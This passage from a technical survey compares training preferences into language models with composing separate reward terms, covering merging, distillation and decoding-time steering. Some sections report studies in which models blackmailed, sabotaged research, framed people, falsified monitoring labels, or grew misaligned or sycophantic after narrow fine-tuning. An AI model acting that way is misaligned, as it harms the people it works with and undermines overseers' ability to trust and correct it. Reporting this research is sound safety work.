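Power sampling is also weak for alignment because it contains no preference. It makes probable texts more probable, which helps if correct reasoning is common in the training data but does not help add a preference that most human text ignores.

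### Whether training reaches further

Contrary to the assumption behind the coverage argument, KL-regularised fine-tuning is in theory subject to the same limit, because its target also contains p0 as a factor. The practical algorithms have the same difficulty. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no passing answer to train on when the base model never solves a prompt, and GRPO gets no reward signal when every answer to a prompt fails.

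Much of the 2026 evidence on reinforcement learning fits this account. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run on Qwen3-14B that raised first-attempt accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model learned to solve 29 school mathematics problems that it had got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved all 29 when given 64 attempts.

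There are exceptions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row and found that training made some of them solvable. As training went on, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the gain did not show in the overall total. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guided the model on a few problems at the edge of its ability, which gave reinforcement learning something to reward. This improved the 256-attempt score more consistently than plain reinforcement learning did.

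New material does not always help, though. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on tasks where each search depends on the result of the previous one. Reinforcement learning enlarged the set of tasks the agent could solve, apparently by making strategies that the base model used occasionally more frequent. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of the same tasks shrank that set. The study covered only one model and 200 training problems, but its results suggest that different kinds of fine-tuning should not be treated as equivalent.

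The best argument that fine-tuning can achieve more than composition is that it can add information. Developers can train on demonstrations, a teacher's hints or whole documents, which may contain information that neither the base model nor a reward supplies. Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward mostly reweights the base model's answers, as composition does, and its main advantage is that generating the reweighted answers then takes less compute.

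### Preferences that guide plans

An AI agent that reads email and runs software makes many small choices before it produces a final answer. A separate harm classifier may give the same score to a command that deletes a temporary file and one that deletes the only evidence of a fraud. To tell them apart, the classifier would need to model the situation about as well as the agent does. Advocates of fine-tuning would rather train the preference into the agent's model, which already has to understand the situation. Anyone who downloads the model also gets the preferences trained into its weights, whereas they can leave out a separate safety term.

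Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues for trained-in values on similar grounds. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company also uses for training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. They concede that clear rules are more predictable and transparent than judgement, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, so they keep a few absolute prohibitions. For everything else they mostly prefer to cultivate the model's judgement, because no list of rules anticipates every situation.

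Their second reason is that even narrow training often has broad effects on a model's picture of what it is. Suppose a developer trains a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does not help the person. The model may generalise to being an entity that protects itself before it helps others. Explaining the purpose of a rule is meant to prevent this. Anthropic gives the same reason for replacing its earlier constitution, which was a list of standalone principles. It says a model needs to understand why its developers want a certain behaviour in order to exercise judgement in new situations.

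Askell and colleagues also hope that Claude will treat safety as "an integral part of its own goals" and not as an external constraint. They argue that a model that always submits to correction is only as good as the people correcting it. The same is true of a composed system, because its behaviour depends on whoever sets the terms and their strengths. Yet Askell and colleagues rank support for human oversight above Claude's other values for now, because training is imperfect and any given model could have harmful values that nobody intended. This concession brings them close to the advocates of composition, who start from the view that people must be able to find and correct mistakes in what a model prefers.

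The main experimental support comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average. The team then fine-tuned it in several ways:

| Training data | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
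|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar transcripts that also include ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row is the most striking because the training data consists of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, with no AI under temptation and no tool use. Claude rewrote each reply in the data to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

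In one of the failed attempts, Kutasov and colleagues selected the training transcripts with the separate preference model that Anthropic then used for RLHF. This worked even worse than the selection behind the 15% figure. They attribute the result to the preference model's poor calibration on how an agent should behave in these situations. A composed system built on that preference model would have had the same weakness in every answer, though a developer could have trained a better one. The experiments compare only different kinds of training, so they don't show how well a separate preference term would have done on the same tests.

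How a model generalises from fine-tuning also depends on what it learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing a specification of intended behaviour before giving them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the earlier documents. Developers can use this to shape a model's values, but it also means that no one can infer those values from the fine-tuning data alone.

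Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor AI systems. The models' training, whatever it involved, had not generalised far enough to prevent this behaviour.

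### Narrow training with broad effects

A small set of advice conversations is so effective because the model generalises from it, but a model can also generalise in unwanted ways. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model only on insecure computer code could make it give badly misaligned answers, even though the training data contained no instructions to do so. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

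In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reproduced the effect with harmful medical advice and looked for ways to contain it. To test whether developers can confine a trained behaviour to its intended setting, they aimed for a model that gave bad advice about medicine and behaved well everywhere else. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the bad advice and had another language model grade its answers to broad, non-medical questions from 0 to 100. The original model never scored below 80, so they counted any lower score as misaligned.

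One study compared seven methods for preserving a model's general alignment while training it on a medical task, using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them much more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The best trade-offs came from DPO and from a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on the good examples, but no method removed the trade-off altogether.

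Even harmless training data can cause unwanted behavior. Azarbal and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2B, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user proposed an answer, which was always right, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm false statements about capital cities and medicine, even when it gave the correct answer if asked directly. The size of the effect varied widely across six training runs.

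A toy experiment by the same team shows how far the effects of a small edit can spread. They taught Gemma a rule that assigned colours to points based on a trigger word, and the model applied it perfectly to seven categories of words. They then trained it to swap the colours for one category, words for positive emotions. It learned the swap, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

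Askell and colleagues recommend explaining the reasons behind a rule, partly because the effects of training can spread in this way. If narrow lessons change a model's general character, a developer does better to teach that character deliberately. The medical experiment suggests that the developer must also test behaviour far from the subject of the training, since a model can behave exactly as trained on that subject and still have changed elsewhere.

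A separate preference term can generalise badly too. A reward model trained on bad medical advice might come to favour bad advice about everything. But the base model would be unchanged, and the developer could apply the faulty term to medical questions only. With fine-tuning, the developer can only encourage such a limit during training, for example with a KL penalty, and then test whether it held.

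## The middle view: train separately, then merge or distil

Some researchers want the advantages of both approaches. They train each preference separately, as advocates of composition recommend, but combine the results into one set of weights that takes no more compute to run than the base model. Merging adds up the weight changes from separate rounds of fine-tuning. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the output of a composed system.

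### Preferences as weight differences

Let θ0 be the base model's weights, and let θi be the weights after fine-tuning a copy of it on preference i alone. The preference vector is the difference between the two lists of numbers:

vi = θi − θ0

The merged model has the weights

θ = θ0 + α1·v1 + α2·v2 + … + αk·vk

Each coefficient αi sets how strongly its vector is applied. With a single vector, a coefficient of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative value pushes the model away from the preference. Adding the vectors takes seconds, but they must all come from models with the same architecture, normally fine-tuned from the same base.

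Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector from the base model lowered the share to 0.8%, compared with 1.8% after fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Image classifiers built by adding two vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models on average, and the best classifier built from eight vectors kept 91.2%.

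In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each reward and took a weighted average of the copies. This is the formula above with coefficients that add up to one, so two equally weighted preferences get 0.5 each. In one test, LLaMA-7B summarised news stories under two rewards, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. Averaging the two trained models in different proportions gave trade-offs nearly as good as those from training a new model for each mix of the rewards. On summaries of Reddit posts, the averaged models did slightly better than the models trained on mixed rewards.

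In image captioning, Rame and colleagues also compared merging two fine-tuned models by averaging their weights with averaging the models' predictions, a method related to composition. Averaging predictions scored higher but requires running both models for every caption. They argue that averaging weights works because it approximates averaging predictions, as long as fine-tuning has not moved the weights far.

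### When adding weights adds preferences

A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token, then exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. Adding to the raw scores therefore multiplies the probabilities, as composition requires. Adding to the weights θ has the same effect only if the scores s(θ) change nearly linearly with the weights.

1. Close to θ0, a straight-line approximation gives s(θ0 + v) ≈ s(θ0) + J·v, where J, the Jacobian, lists how fast each score changes with each weight.
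2. Fine-tuning on preference i alone therefore changes the scores by about J·vi.
3. The merged model's scores are about s(θ0) + α1·J·v1 + … + αk·J·vk, which is the base model's scores plus each preference's own change, multiplied by its coefficient.
4. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product. The merged model's next-token probabilities are roughly proportional to p0 · (p1/p0)^α1 · … · (pk/p0)^αk, where pi is the model fine-tuned on preference i.

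The logarithm of each ratio pi/p0 is the implicit reward, up to a factor set by its temperature. So in the straight-line case, merging applies each implicit reward at its chosen strength, one token at a time.

A network with two weights shows how this fails. Suppose its score is the product a·b and both weights start at 1. One preference raises a to 2, and the other raises b to 2. Either change alone raises the score from 1 to 2, so adding the effects should give 3, but the merged network gives 2·2 = 4. If both changes are scaled by 0.1, the merged score is 1.21, close to the expected 1.20. The error is the product of the two changes, called a cross term, so it is small for small changes but grows quickly as they get larger. Real networks multiply weights across many layers and contain enormous numbers of cross terms. These terms cause interference, in which adding one vector alters the effect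 of another.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether merging works because a model's outputs change almost linearly with its weights during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, separately on eight classification tasks. In one version of CLIP, adding the vectors from all eight tasks raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Applying the same vectors to a linear approximation of the model raised it to only 57.1%, so merging relied partly on effects that the approximation leaves out.

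Their alternative explanation is weight disentanglement, meaning that each vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs, such as traffic signs or satellite photographs. Such vectors don't interfere even if their effects are far from linear. But helpfulness and harmlessness apply to the same prompts, so preference vectors can't be separated by input, and combining them depends more heavily on near-linearity. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers some encouragement, reporting that the internal features of a model with two added vectors are close to the sum of the features of two models with one vector each.

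### Helpfulness and harmlessness as vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, applied merging to helpfulness and harmlessness, which chatbot developers often have to balance. For each preference, they trained one model, the expert, on human comparisons, and a second, the anti-expert, on the same comparisons with the labels swapped, so that it favoured the worse answer. They then subtracted the anti-expert's weights from the expert's to get the preference vector.

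The team trained the models with DPO on about 74,000 comparisons and added both vectors to the base at a coefficient of 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4o judged how often each system refused harmless factual questions.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
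| Preference Vector | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
| Rewarded soups | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Safe-RLHF (joint training, reinforcement learning) | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| BFPO (joint training, a form of DPO) | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% | 1 hour |

Preference Vector is the most helpful and the second least likely to refuse, but the two systems trained by reinforcement learning are clearly more harmless. The training algorithm explains much of this difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging. When Liang and colleagues built their vectors with PPO, which both reinforcement learning systems use, harmlessness rose to 5.93 and helpfulness to 2.47, but the model refused 69.8% of the harmless questions.

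Subtracting the anti-expert also changes both the direction and the length of the vector. Using only the experts' vectors lowered helpfulness from 2.00 to 1.45 and harmlessness from 3.25 to 1.27. But for helpfulness, the expert's and anti-expert's shifts point in roughly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.71). If the two shifts are equally long, their difference is about 1.85 times as long as either. The full vector may therefore do better partly because it moves the weights further, and a larger coefficient on the expert's vector alone might have a similar effect.

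Liang and colleagues then added two more preferences to the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, one for psychologically supportive answers and one for honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Support | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, support | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
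| Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors, every score is above the base model's, and the earlier vectors did not need retraining. The vectors still affect one another. The support vector lowers honesty below the base model's level unless the honesty vector offsets it, and the honesty vector raises helpfulness sharply when the support vector is absent. A measure of the vectors' overlap rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with four.

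### One vector as a dial

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *MEAV*, tested how finely a coefficient can control behaviour. They generated about 38,000 medical, financial and legal questions, each with an expert answer, a generic answer and a polite refusal. Separately for each subject, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to prefer expert answers to generic ones and generic answers to refusals. The difference between each trained model and the original was that subject's "alignment vector". Their main test checked which of the three prepared answers the model gave the highest probability.

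Without a vector, the model favoured the expert answer to 75% of the medical questions and the refusal to none. Adding the medical vector at 0.5 raised the expert share to 95%. At −0.7 the model favoured the generic answer most often, for 44% of the questions, and at −1.2 it favoured the refusal for 84%. GPT-4 judged freely written answers and found that the model refused 75% of medical questions at −1.2, compared with 30% when a prompt told it to refuse.

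The medical vector strongly affected other domains. With the vector at −1.2, the model also favoured refusals for 77% of the financial questions and 74% of the legal ones. Training on medical answers had apparently produced a vector that moved the model between refusal and expertise across domains. The legal vector affected other domains less. In *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, setting the legal vector to −1.4 made the model favour refusals for 80% of legal questions, but only 22% of medical and 37% of financial ones.

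Spill-over makes it harder to set the level for each subject separately. An insurer might want expert legal answers but refusals on medicine and finance. Three subjects with three levels each give 27 combinations, and Shahriar and colleagues found coefficients that reached 22 of them. They counted a combination as reached if the desired level was the most common of the three in every subject, which is a lenient test. For the insurer's combination, the desired answer ranked first in 46% of medical, 42% of financial and 78% of legal cases. A model trained jointly for that combination scored 100%, 99% and 98%.

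The claimed time saving also needs adjusting. Shahriar and colleagues call their method 12 times faster because they put the search over 9,261 settings at 155 hours, against 1,944 hours to train 27 joint models. This leaves out the time spent training the three vectors. If each takes 72 hours, as a joint model does, the total is 371 hours and the method is about five times faster. The vectors are more useful to a developer who expects to change the combination repeatedly, but a developer who needs only one would do better to train it jointly in 72 hours.

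### Making the model linear first

Interference between preferences comes from the curved part of the model's response to its weights, so one remedy is to remove that part before training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did this for CLIP by fine-tuning the model's straight-line approximation. In the version of CLIP described above, adding eight vectors trained this way gave 76.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for ordinary vectors.

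*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) combined the approach with DPO. Tangent-space DPO freezes the base weights θ0, trains only the change v, and uses s(θ0) + J·v as the model's scores, so the third step of the derivation above holds exactly for coefficients of any size. Erdogan trained one vector for helpfulness and one for verbosity on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 6,000 comparisons each, and compared them with ordinary DPO vectors. The percentages below show how often the merged model gave the answer preferred in the data a higher average probability per token than the rejected one. Random guessing would score 50%.

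| Coefficients (helpfulness, verbosity) | Ordinary: helpfulness | Ordinary: verbosity | Tangent-space: helpfulness | Tangent-space: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 80% | 28% | 79% | 31% |
| 1, 0.5 | 40% | 48% | 79% | 34% |
| 1, 1 | 42% | 46% | 79% | 37% |
| 1, 5 | 45% | 44% | 74% | 42% |

Adding half of the ordinary verbosity vector cancelled the gain from the helpfulness vector. In the linearised model, helpfulness fell by only five points even when the verbosity coefficient was 5. The theory predicts this difference, and the result shows that interference can be severe with just two preferences. The evidence for useful control is weaker, because neither method reached 50% on verbosity at any setting in the table. A second test, in which a reward model scored answers to 100 prompts, is hard to rely on because the helpfulness score with the ordinary helpfulness vector alone is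 31.5 in one series of measurements and about 51 in two others.

Linearising also removes part of the reason for merging. The linearised model is no longer an ordinary network with altered weights, and every pass through it also has to compute J·v. Erdogan's training took about 3.5 hours per preference instead of 2.5. The software does not yet support caching, the standard way to avoid recomputing earlier tokens during generation. Erdogan has not tested models larger than one billion parameters or more than two preferences.

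### Distilling guidance in diffusion models

Distillation avoids the problem of linearity because it never adds weights together. The developer builds a composed system, with whatever terms and strengths give good results, then trains a student model to reproduce its output. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a simple case, because the model trains on answers that a separate check has accepted.

In diffusion models, the usual target is classifier-free guidance. At each step, the software runs the network twice, once with the user's prompt c and once without it, and combines the two noise predictions:

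εw = ε(xt) + w·[ε(xt, c) − ε(xt)]

The bracket is the preference term, and w is its strength. Guidance distillation, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a student to predict εw in a single run. The developer uses the original network to compute εw for a noisy image, then adjusts the student to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and εw. For an image that takes 50 steps, this reduces the number of network runs from 100 to 50. Developers can distil a diffusion model guided by a separate preference term in the same way.

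If the developer trains the student at a single strength, say w = 7, the student keeps only the behaviour at that strength. Meng and colleagues made w an input to the student and varied it during training, so users can still adjust the strength within the trained range. If that range includes 0 and 1, the difference between the student's predictions at those two values gives an estimate of the original term.

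Keeping the strength of every preference adjustable becomes harder as preferences are added. Five terms with ten possible strengths each have 100,000 combinations, and training can sample only some of them. The student must generalise to the rest, which brings back the problem of handling many combinations that separate terms were supposed to solve.

### Distilling best-of-N in language models

For language models, a common target is best-of-N, the highest-reward answer out of N samples. In the example with three answers, the base model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the helpfulness term ranks C above B above A. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6^4 = 0.13. It returns A or B if no draw is C, which has probability 0.9^4 = 0.66. The probabilities under best-of-4 are therefore 0.13 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.34 for C.

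The helpfulness-tilted distribution at λ = 1 also gives C a probability of 0.34, but gives A 0.28 and B 0.38. The two targets differ because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards. Raising C's reward from 2 to 100 would change the tilted distribution completely but leave best-of-4 unchanged.

BOND, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, trains a model to match the best-of-N distribution so that users need to generate only one answer. Its training objective mixes the two directions of the KL divergence. One penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-N often returns, and the other for giving answers that best-of-N rarely returns. BOND can also work in stages. Choosing the better of two answers from a model that already matches best-of-2 gives exactly best-of-4, so repeated rounds can reach a large N without generating many answers at once.

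After training, N is fixed and the student produces answers without the reward model. A developer who finds the student over-optimised for the reward model can't lower N from 16 to 4 without an earlier copy of the weights or another round of distillation.

### Which properties survive

| Property | After merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable | Partly: the separate fine-tuned models reveal each preference, but not the interference | Only in the original composed system |
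| Adjustable | Yes, but a change to one coefficient can disturb other preferences | Only if strength is an input, and within the trained range |
| Reversible | Yes, by subtracting the vector | Not for a single preference, unless its strength is an input that can go to zero |

A preference vector is a list of up to billions of numbers and cannot score a text by itself. To audit it, a developer has to run both the base model and the model fine-tuned on that preference, then compute the implicit reward. This would have shown what Erdogan's ordinary verbosity vector did alone, but not that it would cancel the helpfulness vector. Developers therefore need to test each merged model.

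Merging does best on reversibility. Subtracting αi·vi restores the weights the model would have had without that preference, apart from rounding. This is no longer guaranteed if the developer trains the merged model further, because the later training may have built on the preference. A vector can still have much of its usual effect on a model with different training. When Shahriar and colleagues added the medical vector to a model that had already been safety-trained, moving the coefficient from −1 to 1 changed the share of expert answers by 81 percentage points and the safety score by at most 11.

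All of this requires keeping the separate vectors. If a company keeps its four vectors and publishes only the merged weights, it can still adjust or withdraw each preference, but people who download the model cannot.

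## Composing terms in language models: does the output match the formula?

Unlike a merged or distilled model, a composed system has to apply its preference terms while the base model is generating the answer. This is a problem because the reward scores a finished answer, but the system must choose the first token before the rest exists.

Rejection sampling avoids this problem by accepting or rejecting only complete answers, but it can be very slow. Most composition methods for language models instead change the probability of each token, which is much faster, but the texts they produce may not follow the formula.

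### The exact rule for each token

For an unfinished answer s, let ψ(s) be the average of exp(r(y)/λ) over all full answers y that the base model might complete s into, weighted by their probabilities. ψ(s) is high when the base model tends to complete s well. The exact rule for the next token follows in three steps.

1. Add up the tilted probabilities of all complete answers that begin with s. The sum is p0(s)·ψ(s)/Z.
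2. Do the same for s followed by a candidate token v, which gives p0(s)·p0(v | s)·ψ(s + v)/Z.
3. Divide the second sum by the first to get the probability that v comes next:

p*(v | s) = p0(v | s) · ψ(s + v) / ψ(s)

Software that followed this rule at every step would write texts with exactly their tilted probabilities and would never discard an answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy case in which ψ is easy to work out. The base model writes strings of a, b and c, with each letter equally likely, and the preference forbids c. A string with no c so far and k letters still to come has ψ = (2/3)^k, because each remaining letter has a 2/3 chance of not being c. Adding an a or a b multiplies ψ by 1.5, and adding a c makes it zero, so the rule gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each. For strings of 50 letters, rejection sampling would need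 about 640 million attempts on average, while the rule needs one pass of 50 choices.

For a real language model, ψ is as hard to compute as the normaliser Z, which is ψ of the empty answer, because both are sums over every possible completion. Estimating ψ by sampling also takes a lot of compute. Drawing 50 completions for each of 200 likely tokens, at each of 300 positions, requires 3 million completions for one answer. If high rewards are rare, most of those completions won't have one, and the estimates will still be poor. Practical methods therefore replace ψ with something that takes less compute.

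### Predicting how the text will end

The most direct replacement is a trained predictor. Suppose the preference is for an attribute that a finished text either has or lacks, such as formality. Then ψ(s) is the probability that a text beginning with s will have the attribute when finished. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to estimate this probability. They labelled complete texts and gave every possible beginning of each text the label of the whole. During generation, the software multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's output and renormalises. To save time, it considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

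Yang and Klein tested this on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. Given the first line, the system had to write a second line in iambic pentameter that rhymed and ended a sentence. They trained one classifier for each of the three requirements, using 10 million samples from the base model, GPT2-Medium. Samples from the base model are suitable training data because ψ averages over that model's completions. They then added the classifiers' log-probabilities.

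The composed system met all three requirements 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model. In one couplet, it had to rhyme with "fear" on the tenth syllable, so it wrote "pretty" before "clear" to put the rhyme there. Composition also made the writing less natural. It raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, from 44 to 71, while fine-tuning raised it only to 56. The automatic check is a narrow measure of success, since Shakespeare's own lines passed it just 45% of the time.

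### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, built the preference term from two language models. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million inoffensive online comments, to make an expert, and another on about 160,000 toxic ones, to make an anti-expert. At each step, the software combines the raw token scores z of the base model, expert and anti-expert:

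z = z0 + α · (z+ − z−)

DExperts multiplies the base model's probability for each token by (p+/p−)^α, so α sets the strength of the adjustment. When GPT-2 Large continued each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times, 52% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Further pretraining on clean text reduced this to 36%, and DExperts reduced it to 13% with about the same fluency. Using the small GPT-2 as the expert and anti-expert worked as well as using the large one. DExperts also reduced the figure from 52% to 11% for a GPT-3 model that Liu and colleagues could access only through an interface showing the 100 most likely tokens.

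By Bayes' rule, if the expert and anti-expert were perfect models of clean and toxic text from one source, p+/p− would be proportional to the odds that the text ends up clean, whereas FUDGE uses the probability. A token that raises the probability from 98% to 99% hardly changes FUDGE's multiplier, but it doubles the odds, which quadruples DExperts' multiplier at α = 2, the setting Liu and colleagues used. DExperts can therefore change the wording considerably even when the text is already almost certain to be clean.

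Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, turned such methods into a general notation. A user can write a formula such as "child-like model minus 0.6 times adult-sounding model plus formality classifier", and the software adds up the log-probabilities accordingly. To save computation, they let the models in a formula that need less compute draft several tokens before the others check them, which cut model calls by up to 64%. They also proved that, for each next token, the resulting distribution is the best compromise between the formula's terms, measured by a weighted sum of KL divergences. The proof does not extend to the distribution over whole texts.

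### Small models that steer large ones

Emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2024, avoids tuning the large model at all. The developer tunes a small model on the preferences and transfers the change to the large one:

p(v | s) ∝ plarge(v | s) · ptuned(v | s) / puntuned(v | s)

The ratio is the small model's implicit reward, applied one token at a time. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) puts proxy-tuning and GenARM in the same family because they differ mainly in how they estimate each token's reward. Decoding-time realignment uses a similar ratio to imitate training at other strengths, and multi-objective decoding combines several tuned models.

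Under the exact rule, a perfectly tuned small pair would give the ratio ψ(s + v)/ψ(s), but this ψ would average over the small model's completions. Suppose the small model usually fails to finish a proof that begins "By induction". Its ψ for that opening is low, so the pair would steer the large model away from the opening even though the large model could have completed the proof correctly.

GenARM trains a small language model to score each token so that the scores add up to a reward for the whole answer. Human comparisons cover only whole answers, so the training has to divide each judgement among the tokens. Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMdoctor* that this division is unreliable, because it can give high scores to neutral words such as "and" or "the" just because the total for a preferred answer has to be high.

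Their own method, from January 2026, gets token scores from the large model (the "patient") and uses them to train a small guide (the "doctor").

1. They prompt the patient in two ways, once to be helpful and polite and once to leave out important information.
2. For every token in a set of human-rated answers, they measure how much its log-probability differs between the two prompts. They set small differences to zero.
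3. The remaining tokens get a positive reward if they come from a preferred answer and a negative one if they come from a rejected answer.
4. They train the doctor on these rewards, with a constraint that keeps its probabilities consistent across all stretches of a text.
5. During generation, the software multiplies the patient's token probabilities by the doctor's, each raised to an adjustable power.

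The third step is still crude, because it penalizes the tokens of a correct and useful sentence if the answer containing it was rejected. To handle several preferences, a developer can train one doctor model for each and include them all as factors in the product.

### Models that return only text

Many commercial models return text but no token probabilities, so none of the formulas above can be used with them. BBox-Adapter, which Dai and Du describe, needs only sampled text. It trains a small language model g to score outputs, so that the target is p0(y)·exp(g(y)). The scorer learns to rank good answers from the intended field above the base model's answers. Because these lower-ranked answers come from the base model, its unknown probabilities cancel out of the training formula.

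The system generates answers by beam search. The base model proposes several next sentences, the adapter scores them, and the software extends the best few partial answers. The formula describes what g learned, but the system's output follows it only loosely, because beam search looks for high-scoring answers instead of sampling them in proportion to their probability.

### The error in multiplying token by token

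Products of models, such as DExperts, multiply and renormalise probabilities at each token. Even if every model is perfect, the result can differ from the true product of the models over whole texts. Suppose two models each choose X or Y as the first token with probability 50%. After X, both always continue with A. After Y, the first model chooses B 90% of the time and C 10%, while the second chooses B 10% of the time and C 90%. The table compares the two results for this example.

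| Text | First model | Second model | Product before normalising | True product | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 85% | 50% |
| YB | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 7.6% | 25% |
| YC | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 7.6% | 25% |

The true product gives X a much higher probability than Y, because the models' predictions match after X but conflict after Y. The token-by-token method gives X and Y equal chances, because it chooses the first token before this conflict affects the products. After Y, the products for B and C are only 0.09 each, but renormalising scales them up to 50% each, which removes all trace of the conflict.

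Dai and Du write the token-by-token distribution as

q(y) = p1(y) · p2(y) / (Z1 · Z2 · … · ZT)

where Zt is the sum of the products over the vocabulary at step t. If the Zt were the same for every text, dividing by them would do no harm. Here the second one is 1 after X and 0.18 after Y, so the method makes texts beginning with Y 5.6 times too probable relative to XA. Low-temperature sampling misses the power distribution for the same reason. Dai and Du point out that DExperts multiplies token by token without correcting for this.

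The effect is worrying for a safety term. Suppose the base model nearly always follows "Sure, here is how" with instructions that the term penalises, while a refusal would score well under both the model and the term. The true product makes that opening unlikely. A token-level term that does not penalise "Sure" fails to prevent the opening, and can then only reweight continuations that are nearly all bad.

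These errors also accumulate. If a text contained ten independent choices like the one in the table, sampling from the true product would give the X branch every time in 19% of texts, compared with 0.1% for token-by-token multiplication.

Experiments with reward-guided search also suggest that early choices matter most. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) had a model write its answer in blocks, drew several candidates for each block, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. With the same total budget, they could draw three candidates for each of four blocks or start with six and taper to one. Tapering did best, and concentrating on the last blocks did worst. Across eight models and four tasks, tapering beat best-of-30 at equal compute in 31 of 32 comparisons. It also helped a model already tuned with DPO, winning against that model's ordinary output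 on 73% of harmlessness prompts, compared with 62% for best-of-30.

### Correcting the error with many partial answers

The software already computes the normalisers that cause the error as it generates text, so it can also use them to correct the error. Sequential Monte Carlo makes this correction using K partial answers, called particles, which it extends in parallel.

1. Extend each partial answer by one token, using the token-by-token probabilities.
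2. Multiply the weight of each partial answer by its normaliser Zt.
3. When the weights become too unequal, draw a new set of K partial answers from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that some appear several times and others disappear. Then make all the weights equal again.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete, and draw one of them in proportion to its weight.

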